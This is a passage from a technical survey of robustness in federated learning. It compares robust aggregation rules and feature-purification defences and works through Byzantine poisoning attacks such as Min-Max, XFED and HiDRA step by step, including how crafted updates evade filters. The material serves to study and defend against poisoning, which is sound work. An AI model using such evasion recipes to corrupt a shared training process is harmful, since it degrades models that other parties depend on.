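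The bank could ignore the retailer entirely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the joint model is right about 90% of customers and the bank alone is right about 80%. Without the retailer, the attack score would fall to zero and accuracy would drop by 0.10, giving a defence score of 0.93, which is higher than any score in the MNIST or NUS-WIDE columns. The score to compare a defence against depends on how much the partner adds in each dataset, but VFLAIR's defences do not include a model that uses only the active party's features. Without that baseline, a high score doesn't show that a defence is worth using.

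VFLAIR also leaves out defences aimed directly at corrupted inputs, such as adversarial training and feature purification, which estimates the true embeddings before predicting. Adversarial training is slow in vertical systems because computing each perturbation takes extra passes through the parties' models. *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* (Man et al., 2025) reports a version that runs about 3 to 10 times faster with competitive robustness. This version trains against gradient-based perturbations, so it may not protect against missing embeddings.

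### Trainable top models and fewer exchanges

Zou and colleagues conclude that systems with a trainable top model are less vulnerable than those with a fixed one. They reach a similar conclusion about FedBCD, a protocol in which the parties make several local updates between exchanges, five in these tests. Both conclusions cover all 11 attacks together. The scores for the two non-targeted attacks on MNIST look different:

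| Defence and strength | Fixed top model | Trainable top model | Fixed top model with FedBCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, 0.0001 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.809 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.0001 | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.820 |
| Laplace noise, 0.0001 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 0.821 | 0.927 | 0.853 |
| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.851 |
| MID, 100 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.935 |

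With almost no defence, neither change made a noticeable difference. A trainable top model helped most clearly against attacks that read labels directly from gradients, because a trainable layer makes the gradients harder to interpret. That does not hinder a party that sends noise or nothing. VFLAIR's attacker also trained honestly, so nothing in training would have led the top model to give its input less weight.

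FedBCD also helps mainly by sending fewer gradients. Under the ordinary protocol, the active party returns a gradient at every step, including the early steps, when gradients reveal most about the labels. With no defence in place on MNIST, FedBCD did worse than the ordinary protocol against only one of the 11 attacks, the missing-feature attack.

Stronger defences score differently under the three arrangements. Gaussian noise at 0.1 had almost no effect with a fixed top model but scored 0.927 with a trainable one. The score doesn't show whether the noise and trainable model together corrected predictions under attack or only narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy by lowering clean accuracy.

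### Why encryption does not help

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. VFLAIR includes a training protocol based on Paillier encryption, which works as follows:

1. Each passive party encrypts its embedding and sends it to the active party.
2. The active party computes the gradient under encryption and returns it, still encrypted.
3. Each party computes the encrypted gradient of its own weights, adds a random mask and sends the result to a trusted third party, which holds the private key.
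4. The third party decrypts the masked gradient. The passive party removes the mask and updates its weights.

Every step can run correctly even when the embedding is false. If the retailer in the running example encrypts its flipped contribution, the probability of repayment after decryption is 0.43, the same as without encryption.

A party can tamper with values even after they are encrypted. *Vertical Federated Learning: Taxonomies, Threats, and Prospects* (2023) describes an attack during training in which a party replaces one sample's encrypted output with another sample's, also a valid ciphertext, and then swaps the returned gradients to match.

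Encryption can also interfere with other defences. The active party in VFLAIR's protocol never sees an unencrypted embedding, so it can't directly check whether one is 20 times its usual length or pass it through an autoencoder. It would need versions of these checks that work on encrypted values.

Encryption also slows training and can reduce accuracy. Zou and colleagues trained a linear model on Credit, a dataset about loan defaults, in 3 seconds without encryption and 11,149 seconds with it. Some of the delay arose because the software could not use a graphics processor for the encrypted calculations. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.5% because Paillier encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so the protocol has to approximate other operations. For tree-based models, encryption multiplied the running time by 3 to 20 and left accuracy unchanged. The experiments did not test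 resistance to attack.

A bank needs a check on the computation, such as the audit that Huang and colleagues propose, to know whether the retailer ran the agreed model. Even a complete proof that the retailer computed its embedding correctly would not show whether its purchase records were true.

### Later benchmarks and more realistic data

VFLAIR's results date from 2024, and newer benchmarks have done more to change the data than to extend these two attacks. *MARS-VFL* (2025) uses data from practical applications in which different sources supply different features. It compares methods for efficiency, robustness and security, and claims to be the first benchmark to unify the evaluation of robustness in vertical federated learning. BVBench, by Zhao and colleagues, runs nine attacks and eight defences on realistic datasets but covers only backdoors. *VFLAIR LLM*, a library based on VFLAIR,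 splits a large language model between parties and examines the risks of exposing the intermediate results.

Realistic data matters particularly for missing features, because VFLAIR's low score for them on CIFAR-10 could understate the damage in a commercial system whose parties hold less similar information. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual division of CIFAR-10 images as artificial. Half of a photograph of a horse often shows enough of the horse to identify it, so losing the other half does little damage. A bank training a model with a retailer, by contrast, may hold nothing similar to the retailer's purchase records. NUS-WIDE, which pairs images with tags, has a more natural division.

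The measured damage also depends on the number of parties. In VFLAIR's main attack tests, one passive party held half of each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image, a larger share than it would have in a system with many parties. Hong and colleagues varied the number of parties from 4 to 12 while keeping the total set of features the same. Accuracy with missing data generally improved or stayed stable as the number rose, because losing all the informative features at once became less likely. In VFLAIR's tests without an attack, however, moving from two parties to four reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.0% to 74.7% with a fixed top model. Splitting the features among more parties can therefore limit the harm from one absent party but make the model less accurate when there is no attack.

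## Byzantine attacks on model updates, and what carries over

Most defences against non-targeted attacks come from horizontal federated learning, where the server compares clients' updates and limits the influence of unusual ones. The comparison makes sense because every client is estimating the same improvement to the shared model. Most of these defences don't carry over to vertical systems, where the parties, such as a bank and a retailer, send different things.

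### From generals to gradients

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the term "Byzantine" in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the paper's scenario, several generals surround a city and must either all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who may tell different generals different things. The loyal generals need a procedure that leads them to the same plan whatever the traitors do.

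The generals stand for computers in a network. Unlike a computer that crashes and stops sending messages, a Byzantine one may send anything, including plausible false values, because of malice or a fault. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, without signed messages, loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. With three generals, for example, a lieutenant may hear "attack" from the commander and then hear from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying.

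Blanchard and co-authors applied this fault model to machine learning in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Horizontal federated learning is an easier problem than that of the Byzantine generals, because a trusted server receives all the updates and sends every client the same model, so the clients don't have to agree among themselves. The server only has to estimate the average honest update, and an honest majority can be enough for that.

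A Byzantine client may report any update, even one it did not compute from data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to the Drawing Board* that malicious updates and arbitrary system failures look the same to a server trying to detect them.

### Robust aggregation with five clients

Suppose five clients each send a change to one weight. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, while a hostile client sends −20. The mean is −3.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. The table also shows what happens if the hostile client sends 0.85 instead.

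| Rule | What the server does | Result with −20 | Result with 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | −3.2 | 0.97 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | Chooses the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Norm-bounding, limit 1.1 | Shrinks oversized updates, then averages | 0.58 | 0.97 |

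The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates. If at most m of n clients are hostile, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then chooses the update with the lowest score. In this example, Krum uses two neighbours, and an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 while an update of −20 scores about 878.

Krum uses only one client's update and discards the information in the others. Multi-Krum discards less because it selects several updates in turn and averages them. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, which can make it a poor choice even though it resists attacks.

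### Hostile updates that look honest

The trimmed mean gives 0.97 whether the hostile client sends −20 or 0.85. In both cases, the server drops the hostile value as the lowest and an honest 1.1 as the highest. An attacker can therefore do the same damage with a value close to the honest ones.

Three well-known attacks use this idea:

- **A Little Is Enough.** Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each weight. The hostile clients then send values a limited number of standard deviations from the mean. Some honest values lie further out, so a rule that removes outliers may remove those first.
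- **Local model poisoning.** Fang and co-authors (2020) tailor the update to the server's rule. They look for the change that pushes the model furthest against its honest direction while still getting past the rule.
- **Min-Max.** Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, move the hostile update as far as possible without making it further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

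In the five-client example, the two honest updates furthest apart differ by 0.2, so Min-Max allows the attacker to send 0.9. This equals one of the honest updates, yet the trimmed mean is still 0.97.

When a model has many weights, an attacker can shift the average update without sending updates that look unusually distant from the honest ones. Suppose every honest update lies at distance r from the average, each at right angles to the others. Any two honest updates are then √2 × r apart. A hostile update at distance r from the average in a new direction is also √2 × r from every honest one. The honest deviations partly cancel because they point in different directions, but hostile clients can all choose the same direction. If 20 of 100 clients do this, they shift the average by 0.2r in every round.

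Aggregation rules that treat weights separately have a related problem, because small errors in many weights add up, as small changes do in FGSM. An error of 0.033 is small for one weight, but the same error in each of a million weights produces an error vector of length 33.

### Why an error floor remains

Under a carefully limited attack, training may still converge, but to a worse model. Suppose a weight θ has a best value θ*, and the loss is half its squared distance from θ*. The honest gradient is θ − θ*. If the attack adds b to the aggregated gradient in every round, training stops where

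θ − θ* + b = 0

The weight ends up a distance b from its best value, with a loss of b²/2. Training for longer doesn't remove this error, and a lower learning rate only slows the approach to the same point.

Robust aggregation limits b, but the limit depends on how much honest updates vary. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, write the guarantee as

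‖f(X) − μ_S‖ ≤ β √‖Σ_S‖

Here f(X) is the aggregated update, μ_S is the average honest update and ‖Σ_S‖ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. The factor β depends on the aggregation rule. For the median and trimmed mean, the known bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.

If a share ε of clients are hostile, each deviates by δ, and the server accepts their updates, the average shifts by εδ. The more honest clients' updates vary, the larger δ can be while the server still accepts the hostile updates. Some of that variation comes from training on small random batches, and larger batches reduce this part. The rest comes from real differences between clients' data.

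No aggregation rule can eliminate the error that differences between honest clients allow. Suppose 80 clients send 0, 20 send 1, and up to 20 may be hostile. The correct average is 0 if the 20 who sent 1 are hostile, and 0.2 if they are honest clients with unusual data. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. This unavoidable error doubles to 0.2 if the 20 clients send 2, and halves to 0.05 if only 10 of the 100 clients send 1 and the rest send 0.

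### XFED: hostile clients that don't communicate

Many crafted attacks assume that hostile clients pool their honest updates to estimate how much variation the server will accept. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove this requirement. Each attacker sees only its own data and the global models that the server sends it, and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest local model, φ.
2. It records how much each weight of the global model has changed from round to round. From these changes it computes the median plus four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. The length of the resulting vector is μ.
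3. It sends φ − μφ/‖φ‖ in place of φ, which shrinks all the weights towards zero by the same proportion.

Step 3 describes the stronger of two versions. The attackers don't need to agree on a direction because they all start from the same global model. Their local models are similar, so the attackers shift these models in nearly the same direction.

In the main tests, 20% of clients were hostile. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last tenth of the training rounds. The CIFAR-10 test had 50 clients.

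| Aggregation | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, XFED | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0 | 13.6 | 86.5 | 10.0 |
| Median | 94.6 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 56.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 29.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 59.6 |
| FLAME | 93.3 | 14.1 | 84.3 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 88.1 | 80.2 | 71.4 |

FLAME, which clusters updates, did much worse than the simple median. On MNIST, 5% hostile clients were enough to defeat FLAME and four other recent defences. FLTrust did best. It computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset on the server and filters out updates that point in a different direction.

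FLTrust needs trusted data that resemble the clients' data. On Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions, Mouri and colleagues made the trusted set's class distribution more biased, and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. They also object that storing client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that differences between clients' data make poisoning easier. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, however, the measured drop in accuracy shrank as those differences grew, because the model was already less accurate without an attack and had less accuracy to lose. A smaller drop therefore doesn't show that a system is safer.

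### HiDRA and the cost of strong guarantees

Some aggregation rules have a factor β that doesn't grow with the number of weights. They work because a group of attackers large enough to shift the average must also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. The server finds the direction of greatest variance, removes updates that lie far out along it, and repeats until the variance falls below a threshold.

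These calculations are too slow for large models. Practical versions split each update into chunks of about 1,000 weights and filter each chunk separately. Filtering in chunks loses the original guarantee, as the HiDRA attack demonstrated. Lee and colleagues explain that HiDRA places hostile updates just below the filtering threshold.

If every chunk has an error of the same size, the total error across c chunks is √c times the error in one chunk. The image model in Lee and colleagues' tests has about 262,000 weights, or 263 chunks, so its total error could be about 16 times one chunk's.

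Their alternative, RandEigen, compresses each update with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, so it doesn't need to split updates into chunks. It also stops filtering when the largest variance stabilizes, so there is no fixed threshold for an attacker to stay below. The image tests used 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and ran for 100 training steps. The filtering row in the table shows results for the chunked version.

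| Aggregation | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, HiDRA | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.5% | 10.0% | 81.1% | 8.8% |
| Filtering | 93.0% | 9.8% | 81.1% | 10.1% |
| RandEigen | 94.5% | 93.4% | 81.1% | 76.8% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per aggregation, compared with 37 to 40 seconds for filtering. It also protected BERT, a language model, in a sentiment-analysis test with 20 clients, where accuracy under the HiDRA attack was 92.7% with RandEigen and 43.7% with filtering. Lee and colleagues report similar protection when up to 33% of clients are hostile.

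The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It requires the hostile share ε to be no more than one-twelfth, and gives

β = √20 (2/ε + 2)

At one-twelfth, β is about 116, so the theorem allows an error 116 times the honest standard deviation. For comparison, the square root of the number of weights in the image model is 512. RandEigen's theoretical advantage is modest for a small network but grows with model size.

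Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might do harm even if it shifts each update only slightly. They ran their tests before XFED appeared, and Mouri and colleagues did not test XFED against RandEigen, so neither paper shows whether RandEigen would stop XFED.

### EnCAgg: when most clients are hostile

The median and similar rules fail if hostile clients form a majority. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, address this case by assuming that the server already knows a few honest clients. In each round the server does the following:

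1. It projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It groups nearby updates into clusters, using the distance between two known honest updates to decide what counts as nearby.
3. It keeps the cluster that contains the known honest updates, or failing that, the one closest to them. It also sets isolated updates aside for another check.
4. It uses a small neural network to generate artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, then clusters again. The artificial points can connect isolated honest updates to the main group.
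5. It discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest cluster.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Hostile clients could switch between honest and malicious updates from round to round, so the stated share is the maximum that could be malicious in any round. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Aggregation | No attack | Baruch attack, 10% hostile | Min-Max, 10% hostile | Min-Max, 60% hostile |
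|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.1 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 19.0 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

With only two hostile clients, the median and trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. FLTrust also did much worse than in Mouri and colleagues' tests, where the Min-Max attack with 20% hostile clients lowered its accuracy by less than 8 points on CIFAR-10. The experiments used different models and numbers of clients, and FLTrust's results depend on its trusted data. A defence's ranking in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in another system.

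In EnCAgg's 60% setting, only 8 of the 20 clients are honest, and the method assumes the server knows at least two and at most half of those 8. The server could average the updates from the clients it knows and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much the clustering adds.

EnCAgg was tested against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker keeps its updates close to honest ones in the two directions the server examines and changes them in other directions. With 60% of clients hostile, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy, while the next-best method reached 76.1%.

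### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume attackers control 20% or more of the devices in a system with many phones. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million devices to control 25% of them. They tested much smaller shares and distinguished data poisoning, in which a client trains on false data, from model poisoning, in which it changes the update directly. The table shows accuracy with plain averaging.

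| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust when the share of hostile clients is realistic. That is hard to accept for FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, where one hostile client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by 10 points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust aggregation rules, even a 1% share of hostile clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. They found that norm-bounding, which takes little compute, protected about as well as more complicated rules.

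For systems that join up to about a hundred organisations, they found data poisoning completely ineffective. They also consider model poisoning unlikely there because the organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, though this is a judgement about how organisations behave, not an experimental result.

Mouri and colleagues disagree that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware could infect many phones, each of which would attack independently, with no control server for investigators to find. This makes an attack easier to coordinate, but the attacker still has to infect the phones, and reaching 20% of a million participants would mean infecting 200,000 devices.

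Their experiments don't directly contradict the earlier results either, because the lowest hostile share in their published range is 1%, 100 times the 0.01% in the table above. They simulated 50,000 clients, with the server choosing 500 per round. A 20% hostile share puts about 100 hostile clients in each round. At 0.01%, the whole system would have five hostile clients, and only about one round in 20 would include any of them.

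Attackers might also gain control of a large share of clients by registering fake ones, as the MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks do. Checking clients' identities can make this harder. In Mouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 62 points under plain averaging but by only 3.5 under Multi-Krum.

For a large phone network that verifies its clients, the results for a small share of dishonest clients are more relevant. They have little bearing on a system made up of a bank and one retailer, where a single dishonest party is half the participants.

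### Counterparts of perturbation, noise and absence

Each non-targeted attack on embeddings has a counterpart in horizontal federated learning, but the effects can be very different.

A horizontal client can poison its local data more easily than a passive party such as a retailer can. It has the labels, which a passive party lacks, and a full copy of the model, so it can compute an adversarial perturbation without waiting for a returned gradient. It can also flip the labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened label flipping by choosing how many labels to flip. Flipping more labels produces a larger and more harmful update, but a robust aggregation rule is more likely to limit it.

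Random noise in an embedding corresponds to a random model update. If one of 100 clients sends an update with noise of standard deviation s, plain averaging reduces the standard deviation to s/100. Noise with a mean of zero also tends to cancel over many rounds. But when a retailer sends a noisy embedding for a customer, no other party sends a second copy to average it with.

The same difference appears when a client flips the sign of what it sends. If one of five similar clients sends −1 instead of 1, the average is 0.6, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. When the retailer in the running example flips the sign of its contribution, the bank's prediction for that customer changes from correct to incorrect.

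Missing embeddings correspond to clients that drop out or respond too late (stragglers), which horizontal systems handle routinely. In Mouri and colleagues' large simulation, each round excluded 99% of clients by design. If the client that would have sent 1.1 drops out of the four honest clients, the average changes only from 1.0 to 0.97.

Client absence can still bias a horizontal model if it follows a pattern. If slow phones regularly miss the deadline, the model will learn less about how their owners type. The remaining clients can still train every weight, but in a vertical model, if a retailer drops out, the bank may have no other source of information about what its customers buy.

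### When false data is as harmful as a false update

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that any data-poisoning attack is also a possible attack on model updates, because a client can train on false data and send the resulting update. It is less obvious that every attack on model updates can be reproduced by poisoning data. A client that follows the training procedure can send only updates that some dataset would produce, which seems to limit the damage.

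Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this limit can disappear. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a model θ_n and all users share a common model ρ. Training minimises

Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

The first sum measures how well each user's model fits that user's data, D_n. The second penalises differences between the users' models and the shared one.

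Their theorem concerns an attacker who wants to move ρ to a chosen target. If false gradients can bring ρ to the target, some false dataset can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes, and vice versa. To build the dataset, the attacker works out which local model would have the desired effect, generates random inputs and labels them with that model's outputs, after which it can train honestly on the data.

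Suppose five users fit models of the form y = θx, and R is the squared difference between ρ and θ_n, so the shared model is the average of the users' models. Four honest users have enough data to keep their models close to 1. To make the average −1, the attacker needs a local model of −9, so it supplies data such as an input of 1 with the answer −9 and an input of 2 with the answer −18. A server that checks only the attacker's calculations will find no error.

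The theorem has several conditions:

- **Convex losses.** Linear and logistic regression satisfy this, but neural networks generally don't.
- **A constant learning rate and a suitable penalty.** The penalty must grow without limit as a user's model moves away from the shared one.
- **A gradient attack that converges.** The false gradients must settle down, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing them.
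- **Learning from enough data.** Any user who supplies enough consistent data must be able to make their own model approach the one they want.

The last condition helps reconcile the theorem, which lets the attacker supply as much data as it needs, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that limiting each client's data is an effective defence against data poisoning. The limit may have to be strict, because Farhadkhani and colleagues report that their practical attack needed very little data.

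They also found a simple protection, which is to replace the squared penalty with one whose gradient has a maximum length. This limits the attacker's pull on the shared model, however extreme the attacker's own model is, and works much like norm-bounding.

The theorem doesn't cover vertical federated learning, because its construction requires the attacker to have its own labels and a complete local model, and a passive party has neither. A retailer that controls its transmissions doesn't need to construct a dataset anyway, because it can send any embedding directly.

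### Why the median does not transfer

Parties in vertical federated learning each contribute a different part of a prediction, not separate estimates of the same quantity. Suppose a bank predicts repayment by adding contributions from five parties. Four contribute 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The fifth is a credit bureau that knows the customer recently defaulted elsewhere, and it contributes −4. The sum is −2.2, which gives a repayment probability of 0.10.

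If the bank takes the median, 0.4, and multiplies it by five to replace the sum, it gets 2.0, and the probability of repayment rises to 0.88. All five parties were honest, but the bank has ignored the bureau, the only one that knew about the default. A trimmed mean would also drop the bureau's contribution, and Krum would choose one of the other four.

Comparing embeddings is even less meaningful when they have several elements. The third element of the bank's embedding might reflect income, while the third element of the retailer's reflects how often someone shops, so their median has no useful interpretation. Many vertical systems also have only two parties, so there would be no majority even if their embeddings were comparable.

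The bank can still adapt some horizontal defences. It can limit the length of the retailer's embeddings based on those it received in training, although this would not stop a flipped embedding of normal length. It can also use trusted records to test the retailer's contribution, much as FLTrust uses trusted data to test updates.

Robust aggregation could also help if the bank applies it across customers instead of parties. During training, each customer's record produces a gradient for the bank's own weights, and these gradients do all estimate the same improvement. If the retailer falsifies only a few records, the bank could filter out their unusual gradients. Lee and colleagues used RandEigen in a similar way when training on pooled data, and reduced the success rates of two targeted attacks from over 85% to below 5%. They did not test it with vertical parties, and filtering would not help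 if the retailer falsified most of its records or waited until inference to falsify them.

Where parties' features overlap, that redundancy can partly replace an honest majority. The table compares the two settings.

| | Horizontal federated learning | Vertical federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An update to the shared model | An embedding for each customer |
| Attacker's knowledge | The full model and its own labelled data; other clients' updates only if attackers share them | Its own features and local model; gradients in some protocols; labels only if it can infer them |
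| Redundancy | Many clients estimate the same improvement | Parties may hold information that no one else has |
| Phase | Training | Training and inference |
| Applicable defence | Median, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, norm-bounding, trusted data | Length limits, tests on trusted records, consistency checks between parties, training for absent parties |

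## Recovering the true features

If the parties' features overlap, the embeddings from honest parties contain some information about what a false or missing embedding should have been. Feature purification uses this overlap to repair the joint embedding before the top model makes its prediction.

### A few wrong blocks

Suppose a telephone company joins the bank and the retailer. Customers who pay their phone bills on time tend to have healthy balances and steady shopping habits, so the three parties' contributions rise and fall together. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each customer's true contributions are exactly z times (0.4, 0.7, 0.6), where z varies by customer. The joint embedding has three numbers, but all normal embeddings lie on one line. With real data, normal embeddings lie near a curved surface, or manifold, that has fewer dimensions than the embedding itself.

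The customer in the running example has z = 1, which gives a sum of 1.7 and a repayment probability of 0.85. If the retailer flips the sign of its contribution, the bank receives (0.4, −0.7, 0.6), which is not on the line. This could mean that z = 1 and the retailer's number is wrong, or that z = −1 and the other two are wrong. A bank that assumes most parties are honest will choose the first explanation and replace −0.7 with 0.7.

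Each party supplies one block of the joint embedding. A dishonest party can change its own block by any amount but can't change the others, so the errors fill a few blocks and leave the rest clean.

The projection defence that feature flipping was designed to beat does not use this pattern. It moves the embedding to the nearest point on the line by squared distance. Here that point is z ≈ 0.03, which removes nearly all the evidence. If the retailer amplifies its flipped contribution to −2.1, the nearest point is z = −0.94 and the repayment probability is 0.17, compared with 0.25 without the defence.

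### RVFR's four stages

*RVFR*, the 2021 workshop paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues, purifies embeddings during both training and inference. Training has four stages:

1. **Quarantine.** The server trains each party's local model separately, so a bad party can't influence the others through a shared loss.
2. **Learning the surface.** The server collects the parties' embeddings and trains an autoencoder on them, while allowing a small share of the samples to be outliers.
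3. **Purifying.** For each training sample, the server looks for a point on the surface that differs from the received embedding in as few blocks as possible.
4. **Training the top model.** The server trains it on the purified embeddings.

At inference, the server repeats stage 3 for each new sample.

Stage 2 depends on the attacker corrupting few samples. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that the autoencoder finds the right surface when the surface is flat and the corrupted share β satisfies

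β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121μr)

Here r is the number of dimensions of the surface, and μ, which is at least 1, measures how much any dimension depends on a few samples. With r = 10 and μ = 1, the limit is 0.74% of samples. A backdoor attacker has a reason to stay near such a limit because it wants the model to work normally on everything else, but a non-targeted attacker has no such reason. P-GAN, for example, poisoned 20% of the attacker's data.

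### How CoPur purifies an embedding

In *CoPur* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues extended purification to missing blocks. They dropped the defence of training and assumed that training is free of attacks. The server trains the local models in the usual way. It then trains an autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, to reproduce the clean joint embeddings, and trains the top model on the autoencoder's outputs. The code between E and D has fewer dimensions than the embedding, so the autoencoder can reproduce only embeddings that follow the usual patterns.

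At inference, the server receives the blocks h_Ω from the set Ω of parties that reply. It looks for the embedding l that solves

min over l of Σ_{i∈Ω} 1{[h − l]_i ≠ 0}, subject to D(E(l)) = l

The sum counts the parties whose blocks must be wrong if l is correct, and the constraint keeps l on the surface. Missing blocks aren't included in the sum, so the server fills them with values that fit the other blocks.

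Finding the smallest count is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore replace the count with the sum of the lengths of the corrections:

min over l of Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖[h − l]_i‖₂, subject to D(E(l)) = l

Because the lengths are not squared, one huge error can't dominate the sum, for the same reason that one extreme value can't drag a median far. In the three-party example, the sum is

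0.4|1 − z| + 0.7|1 + z| + 0.6|1 − z|

It has its minimum, 1.4, at z = 1 and equals 2.0 at z = −1. If the retailer sends −2.1, the minimum stays at z = 1, so the amplification that made the projection fail has no effect.

However, the relaxation can lead the server to change the wrong contributions. If the telephone company's contribution is usually 0.2 instead of 0.6, minimising the count still gives z = 1, which implies one wrong block, whereas z = −1 implies two. But the sum of lengths is 1.4 at z = 1 and 1.2 at z = −1, so the server picks z = −1 and changes the two honest contributions to agree with the false one. The repayment probability becomes 0.21, compared with 0.475 without purification.

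A real autoencoder reproduces even clean embeddings imperfectly, so the final version lets l lie slightly off the surface, by a total of at most δ. The server searches along the surface by gradient descent for up to 100 steps, then refines the result for about ten more by minimising

Σ_{i∈Ω} ‖[h − l]_i‖₂ + τ Σ_i ‖[D(E(l)) − l]_i‖₂

with τ set to 1,000. It passes D(E(l)) to the top model. Each test sample took a few seconds on the hardware of the time. A bank could afford that for a loan application but perhaps not for a card payment.

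### When recovery is possible

Take any two different points on the surface, r′ and r″, and call their difference v. If some blocks are missing and the rest are correct, the server can recover the true embedding exactly when

v_Ω ≠ 0 for every such pair

Any two normal embeddings must differ in at least one block that arrived. Otherwise, the server couldn't tell which was the true one.

If up to q of the blocks that arrived are also corrupted, with q less than half of them, the condition is stricter. For every way of splitting Ω into a set S̄ of q blocks and the remaining set S,

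Σ_{i∈S} ‖v_i‖ > Σ_{i∈S̄} ‖v_i‖

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Replacing the true embedding with another normal one increases the corrections needed for the honest blocks by Σ_S ‖v_i‖ and reduces those for the corrupted blocks by at most Σ_S̄ ‖v_i‖. If the increase is always larger than this maximum reduction, the true embedding has the smallest total correction. In the example, the honest parties' weights add up to 1.0 and the retailer's is 0.7, so the condition holds when the retailer is the attacker. With the smaller telephone company, the honest parties' weights add up to 0.6, so the condition fails.

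For an imperfect autoencoder, the left side must exceed the right by more than 2δ whenever v is longer than some distance Δ. The recovered embedding is then within Δ of the one the autoencoder would produce from clean data. If the top model's prediction is the same everywhere within that distance, the attack can't change it, though the clean prediction may still be wrong.

#### Identical and unrelated features

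If every party sends the same embedding, all the blocks of v are equal and the condition becomes |Ω| − q > q. Nearly half of the parties can then be corrupted, for example four out of ten or 50 out of 101. Purification becomes a form of median, and the vertical system has the same redundancy as a horizontal one.

At the opposite extreme, the parties' features are unrelated and any combination of blocks is normal, so two normal embeddings can differ in the retailer's block alone. If the retailer sends nothing, the other blocks fit both embeddings equally well. If it sends a false block, that block fits the others as well as the true one would. In both cases, the server cannot recover any of the retailer's true features.

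Commercial systems fall between these extremes. When the other parties' data predict the retailer's data more accurately, a false embedding is easier to repair, but the bank had less reason to bring in the retailer.

#### A guarantee that nobody has computed

CoPur is "certifiably robust" only if the condition holds, which is hard to check. In the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, Liu, Xie and colleagues say they can calculate how many corrupted parties the method tolerates only in extreme cases, such as when the embeddings are identical.

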